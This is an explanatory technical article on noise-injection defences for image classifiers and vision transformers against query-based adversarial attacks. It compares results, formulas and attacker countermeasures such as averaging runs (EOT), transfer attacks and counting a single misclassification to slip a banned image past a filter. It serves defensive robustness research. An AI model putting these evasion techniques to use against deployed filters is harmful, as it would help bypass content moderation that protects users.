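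Transformers kept an advantage on images that differ from the training data but are not adversarial. Bai and colleagues tested pairs of networks on corrupted images, stylised images and natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. DeiT-Mini, with about 10 million weights, did much better than ResNet-18, with about 12 million. DeiT-S matched or beat ResNet-101, which is nearly twice its size. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) tested ResNet variants with depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. Trained with DeiT's standard 300-epoch recipe, these variants reached similar clean accuracy to DeiT but were clearly less robust on these kinds of images.

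This could explain why injected noise protects transformers so well. A network that tolerates corrupted images may also tolerate more injected noise before its clean accuracy drops by two points, and more noise disrupts a query attack more. Testing this conjecture would require comparing the noise levels that each network tolerated, which Nguyen and colleagues don't list alongside their results.

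### Compared with noise on the image

Moving the noise from the image to hidden features helps VGG19 a great deal on CIFAR-10, and the other networks much less. Each cell in the next table gives robust accuracy after 10,000 queries, first with noise on the image and then with noise on hidden features. The noise lowers clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

| Network | Square | SignHunt | NES |
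|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 27.1% / 58.4% | 21.8% / 42.4% | 58.0% / 77.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.8% / 52.8% | 26.0% / 30.6% | 85.4% / 86.2% |
| ViT | 61.2% / 62.7% | 33.3% / 40.7% | 87.0% / 85.6% |
| DeiT | 67.6% / 67.9% | 39.2% / 43.4% | 90.0% / 88.3% |

Under the Square attack, feature noise had an advantage of 31 percentage points in VGG19, 1.5 in ViT and 0.3 in DeiT. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so feature noise showed no clear advantage in either transformer. At the higher noise level, feature noise was 4.5 points better than image noise in ViT and 2.7 points worse in DeiT.

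Results are mixed under the other two attacks, with feature noise keeping an advantage of four to seven points in the transformers under SignHunt but falling slightly behind under NES. NES is the least informative of the three attacks because it was so weak here that even an undefended ViT kept 43.6% accuracy after 10,000 queries.

Skip connections are at least as plausible an explanation for the small advantage as attention, which averages out noise. ResNet-50 contains no attention, yet its results resemble those of the transformers more than those of VGG19. ResNet-50, ViT and DeiT all have skip connections, while VGG19 has none. The noise also entered near the end of the network, where few attention layers remain to average it. Still, two convolutional networks are too few to decide between the explanations.

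### How noise misleads a query attack

The theory of Nguyen and colleagues gives a more specific explanation. Suppose the attacker has an image $x$ and tries a small random step $u$, whose entries are normally distributed with variance $\mu$. The attacker wants to lower an objective $L$, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. To find out whether the step helps, the attacker runs the network on $x$ and on $x+u$. The two runs contain different noise, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, with variance $\nu$ in every entry of the hidden features $h$. To first order, the attacker measures the change

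$$\nabla_x L\cdot u \;+\; \nabla_h L\cdot(\delta_2-\delta_1).$$

The term $\nabla_x L\cdot u$ is the real effect of the step, and the rest is noise. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, and the ratio of their standard deviations is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2\nu}{\mu}}\;\frac{\|\nabla_h L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|}.$$

The attacker draws the wrong conclusion if the noise has the opposite sign to the real effect and is larger. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives

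$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{r}=\frac{\arctan r}{\pi}.$$

The probability is 3% for $r = 0.1$, 25% for $r = 1$ and 47% for $r = 10$. It can't exceed 50%, where the attacker does no better than chance, so adding more noise eventually stops helping the defender.

The noise also affects clean images. If the network classifies an image correctly with a margin of $m$ in the objective, the noise causes an error in a single run with a probability of about

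$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{\nu}\,\|\nabla_h L\|}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ as in the definition of GELU. The product $\sqrt{\nu}\,\|\nabla_h L\|$ appears both here and in $r$, which is why, for a single image, moving the noise to another layer doesn't improve the trade-off.

Over a whole dataset, the choice of layer can still matter. The best layer for adding noise has a small gradient for images with a narrow margin and a large gradient for images with a wide margin. The noise then seldom changes the prediction on a clean image but still disrupts attacks on wide-margin images. Nguyen and colleagues compared these quantities across the layers of VGG19 and found that deeper layers offered a better trade-off than the input.

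The trade-off also improves if the ratio of the two gradients grows during the attack, as it did in VGG19. The ratio hardly grew in ResNet-50 and DeiT on CIFAR-10, and Nguyen and colleagues link this to the small improvements in those networks. In ViT, it grew on ImageNet but not noticeably on CIFAR-10. The explanation fits the large advantage of feature noise over image noise in VGG19, but a growing ratio doesn't guarantee a large advantage, since feature noise was only two percentage points better in ViT on ImageNet.

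The formula also predicts that larger trial steps help the attacker, because they increase the real effect relative to the noise. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by starting Square with squares covering 30% of the image instead of 5%. ViT's accuracy after 1,000 queries fell from 63.9% to 51.9% with feature noise, and from 63.0% to 47.1% with image noise. The advantage of feature noise thus rose from about one percentage point to almost five, so its size depends partly on how the attacker configures the attack.

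### Early layers and late layers

Nguyen and colleagues also added noise to one layer of the ViT at a time. They did this once with the same noise variance for every layer, and once with the noise adjusted so that each version lost about four percentage points of clean accuracy. The layers rank differently in the two tests. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries.

| Layer | Mean gradient norm | Square, same noise | Square, same clean loss | SignHunt, same noise | SignHunt, same clean loss |
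|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 77.3% | 67.5% | 26.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 0.462 | 75.3% | 69.0% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| 8 | 0.324 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 26.9% | 37.2% |
| 11 | 0.214 | 48.3% | 78.0% | 23.1% | 43.9% |

Adding noise at layer 1 protects against the Square attack much better than adding the same amount at layer 11. This is mostly because the gradient norm is 2.9 times as large at layer 1, so the same noise causes about eight times as much variance in the attacker's objective. The noise probably also reduces clean accuracy more at layer 1, but clean accuracy was not reported for this test.

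When every version loses the same amount of clean accuracy, layer 11 is best under both attacks. A defender who compared the versions only at equal noise would wrongly choose a layer at the other end of the network.

The gradients also show that noise at layer 1 disturbs the output more than noise at layer 11, even though the layer 1 noise passes through many more attention layers that could average it away. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the skip connections carry a token's noise past each average. The comparison doesn't measure the averaging itself, because features tend to grow with depth, which makes the same $\nu$ relatively smaller in later layers. The gradient norm also sums over all tokens, and near the end of the network the patch tokens have few layers left in which to influence the classification token.

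The exact accuracies are less certain than the ranking. With noise at layer 11, ViT reached 78.0% accuracy under the Square attack, but it reached only 66.2% in the main experiment, which added noise at the penultimate layer and had a similar loss of clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference. The layer tests also don't separate attention from feed-forward layers, because each "layer" is a whole transformer block.

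### When the attacker averages

An attacker can run the network several times on each candidate image and average the outputs. Nguyen and colleagues tested this form of expectation over transformation (EOT) on VGG19 and ResNet-50, but not on the transformers. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the Square attack uses 10,000 queries, either as 10,000 single runs or as 1,000 averages of ten runs.

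| Network and defence | Single runs | Averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, noise on the image | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| VGG19, noise on hidden features | 58.4% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, noise on the image | 48.8% | 13.3% |
| ResNet-50, noise on hidden features | 52.8% | 21.1% |

For the same number of queries, an attacker gains much more from averaging than from trying more candidates. Under averaging, feature noise retains about 40% of its gain over the undefended network in both VGG19 and ResNet-50, while image noise retains 11% in VGG19 and 27% in ResNet-50. The two ResNet-50 columns use slightly different noise levels. In ResNet-50, averaging increases the advantage of feature noise over image noise from 4 to 8 percentage points. The advantage could also grow in a transformer, where it is close to zero under Square without averaging.

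How many runs an attacker needs depends on the noise in the objective. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of that noise, and $D$ the real difference between two candidate images. If the attacker averages $n$ runs for each, the measured difference has noise of standard deviation $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To choose the wrong candidate no more than 5% of the time, the attacker needs

$$n \approx 2\times 1.645^2\,\frac{s^2}{D^2}\approx 5.4\,\frac{s^2}{D^2}.$$

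This gives 87 runs if the standard deviation is four times the difference, and six if the two are equal. Cutting the standard deviation to a quarter therefore cuts the number of runs to about a sixteenth.

This has a direct consequence for attention. Independent noise on the values leaves a head with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$, where $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of tokens. If the later layers pass the noise on roughly linearly, the number of runs is proportional to

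$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}.$$

A head that averages over 16 tokens thus lets the attacker average over one-sixteenth as many noise samples. Noise on the hidden units of a feed-forward layer is not reduced this way within the layer. This is an inference from the variance formulas, and no published experiment appears to have tested it in a vision transformer. The defender could compensate by adding more noise to the values, which would again lower clean accuracy.

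The need to preserve clean accuracy limits how many extra queries the defender can force the attacker to make. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly with a margin of 1 in the objective. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.43 then changes the answer in 1% of runs. If one attack step lowers the margin by 0.1, an attacker who compares single runs will misjudge that step 43% of the time, but averaging 100 runs per candidate reduces this to 5%. Small noise can therefore hinder a query attack considerably without harming clean images much, but it only increases the number of queries needed and doesn't prevent the attack.

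### Evidence on averaging in transformers

Aldahdooh and colleagues did use EOT against vision transformers, but their defences processed the image rather than the activations. They generated adversarial images with PGD at a budget of 4 grey levels, then cleaned them with non-local means, total variation minimisation (which smooths an image while preserving its edges) or JPEG compression (which removes fine detail). In the EOT version, the attacker looked for images that stayed adversarial across a set of five such transformations.

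The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly after cleaning. T2T-ViT-24 is a transformer that merges neighbouring patches before the main network processes them. The first figure in each cell is for an attack without EOT, and the second is for an attack with EOT.

| Network | Non-local means | Total variation minimisation | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 64.1% / 13.6% | 41.5% / 5.6% | 9.8% / 5.2% |
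| T2T-ViT-24 | 81.9% / 34.0% | 78.8% / 17.9% | 76.1% / 29.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.1% / 18.7% | 73.7% / 11.0% | 72.1% / 14.6% |

All three networks lose most of their protection, though T2T-ViT-24 holds up best. ViT-B/16 does worse than ResNet-50 with every method in the table, with or without EOT, so these results don't suggest that plain vision transformers resist averaging better than convolutional networks.

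In this experiment, the attacks without EOT did not account for the defence at all, while the EOT attacks did. The drop therefore combines the effect of knowing the defence with the effect of averaging. The tests on VGG19 and ResNet-50 isolate averaging more cleanly because, with injected noise, an attacker can know about the defence and still follow the result of a single noisy run.

### Attacks that get around the noise

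The design of randomised feature defence implies that most adversarial images still exist. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise is small enough for the average output to equal that of the original network, and they count an image as adversarial if it fools the randomised network on average. Every adversarial image for the original network is therefore also adversarial for the defended one, and the noise can only make such images harder to find.

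An attacker can avoid the defence by finding adversarial examples on another model. If the original model is public, the attacker can run a white-box attack on it and submit the resulting images to the defended model. Nguyen and colleagues leave these transfer attacks to future work.

Noise also protects less well against some query attacks than against Square. RayS, for example, uses only the predicted class and searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. On CIFAR-10, the ViT's accuracy under RayS rose from 2.0% without a defence to 17.5% with feature noise and 16.0% with image noise. On ImageNet, it rose from 1.7% to 41.0% and 41.3%, respectively. The gain on ImageNet is still substantial, but the gain on CIFAR-10 is far smaller than under Square, and feature noise has little or no advantage over image noise on either dataset.

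Another defence in the same study shows why high accuracy under Square can mislead. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the model's returned scores to point the attacker in the wrong direction, without changing the predicted class. With 1,000 Square queries, it kept the ViT's accuracy at 66.6%, compared with 63.7% for feature noise. But AAA removes no adversarial images, and under RayS the ViT's accuracy on ImageNet was 2.2%, almost the same as without a defence.

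Measured robustness also depends on how successes are counted. A real attacker may need only one misclassification, for example to get a banned picture past a filter. When Nguyen and colleagues counted a single wrong answer as a success instead of applying the majority rule, the ViT's accuracy on ImageNet after 10,000 Square queries dropped from 60.2% to 44.8% with feature noise and from 58.1% to 44.0% with image noise. Some of these successes are accidents in which the noise pushed a borderline image over the decision boundary. An attacker who can try again could still use them, though the defender could block a user who repeatedly submits nearly the same image.

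Against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.03, the results at first seem to favour the transformer:

| Network | PGD, no defence | PGD, feature noise | Carlini–Wagner, no defence | Carlini–Wagner, feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 3.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 34.9% |
| ViT | 1.7% | 26.0% | 39.2% | 55.1% |

Under PGD, feature noise gains 24 percentage points in the ViT and only 2 in VGG19. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the noise turns the network into a smoothed classifier, which is possible but fits poorly with their assumption that the noise leaves the average output unchanged. The noise would also produce the gain if it disturbed the gradients the attack uses, and their description of the white-box test doesn't mention averaging gradients over the noise. Popovic and colleagues found that noise seemed to make ResNet-50 more robust but made it less robust under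 EOT, which does this averaging. The ViT's gain needs the same test before a defender can rely on it.

### Compared with adversarial training

Injected noise is attractive partly because adversarial training is expensive. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes it as notoriously resource-intensive, whereas a defender can add noise to a finished network in minutes. The two can also work together. On ResNet-20, Nguyen and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries:

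| Defence | Square | NES | SignHunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 32.5% | 67.6% | 31.7% |
| Feature noise | 37.6% | 44.1% | 41.7% |
| Both | 77.8% | 80.6% | 67.0% |

Under the Square attack, combining the defences gives more than twice the accuracy of either one alone. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes the objective change less with each attack step, so the same noise hides the change better. The smaller change corresponds to a smaller input gradient in the formula for $r$.

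Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this combination on a transformer or with averaging. Other kinds of randomness in transformers have given much less favourable white-box results. Gong and colleagues' random tokens raised accuracy under PGD by about one percentage point, and PixelDP noise lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained transformer. So adversarial training and noise may complement each other against an attacker limited to few queries, even if the noise helps little or hurts against an attacker who has the model's weights.

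Defences based on noise also can't be compared with the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench, because the leaderboard is meant for models without randomness. According to its documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, defences that break this and two related rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, except for those with provable guarantees.

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list, gives 71.1% as the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels. All three models on the list are versions of WRN-70-16, a very wide convolutional network with skip connections, but three models are too few to show that convolutional networks lead. Researchers have also trained vision transformers for this benchmark, using patches of only 2 × 2 pixels.

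Still, 71.1% is well above the 57% that Jain and Dutta reached with a vision transformer. The models differ in size and training, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

In 2021, adversarial training didn't seem to give transformers an advantage. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite a finding by Shao and colleagues that an adversarially trained vision transformer was no more robust than a large convolutional network, possibly because the transformer needed more data or longer training.

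More recent results on ImageNet are mixed. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the vision transformer's patch embedding with a convolutional stem, a short series of convolutions that turns the image into tokens more gradually. They made the same change to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. After both were adversarially trained against L∞ attacks, the modified ConvNeXt was the most robust to L∞ attacks across a range of model sizes. The modified vision transformer was the most robust to L1 and L2 attacks, which neither network was trained against.
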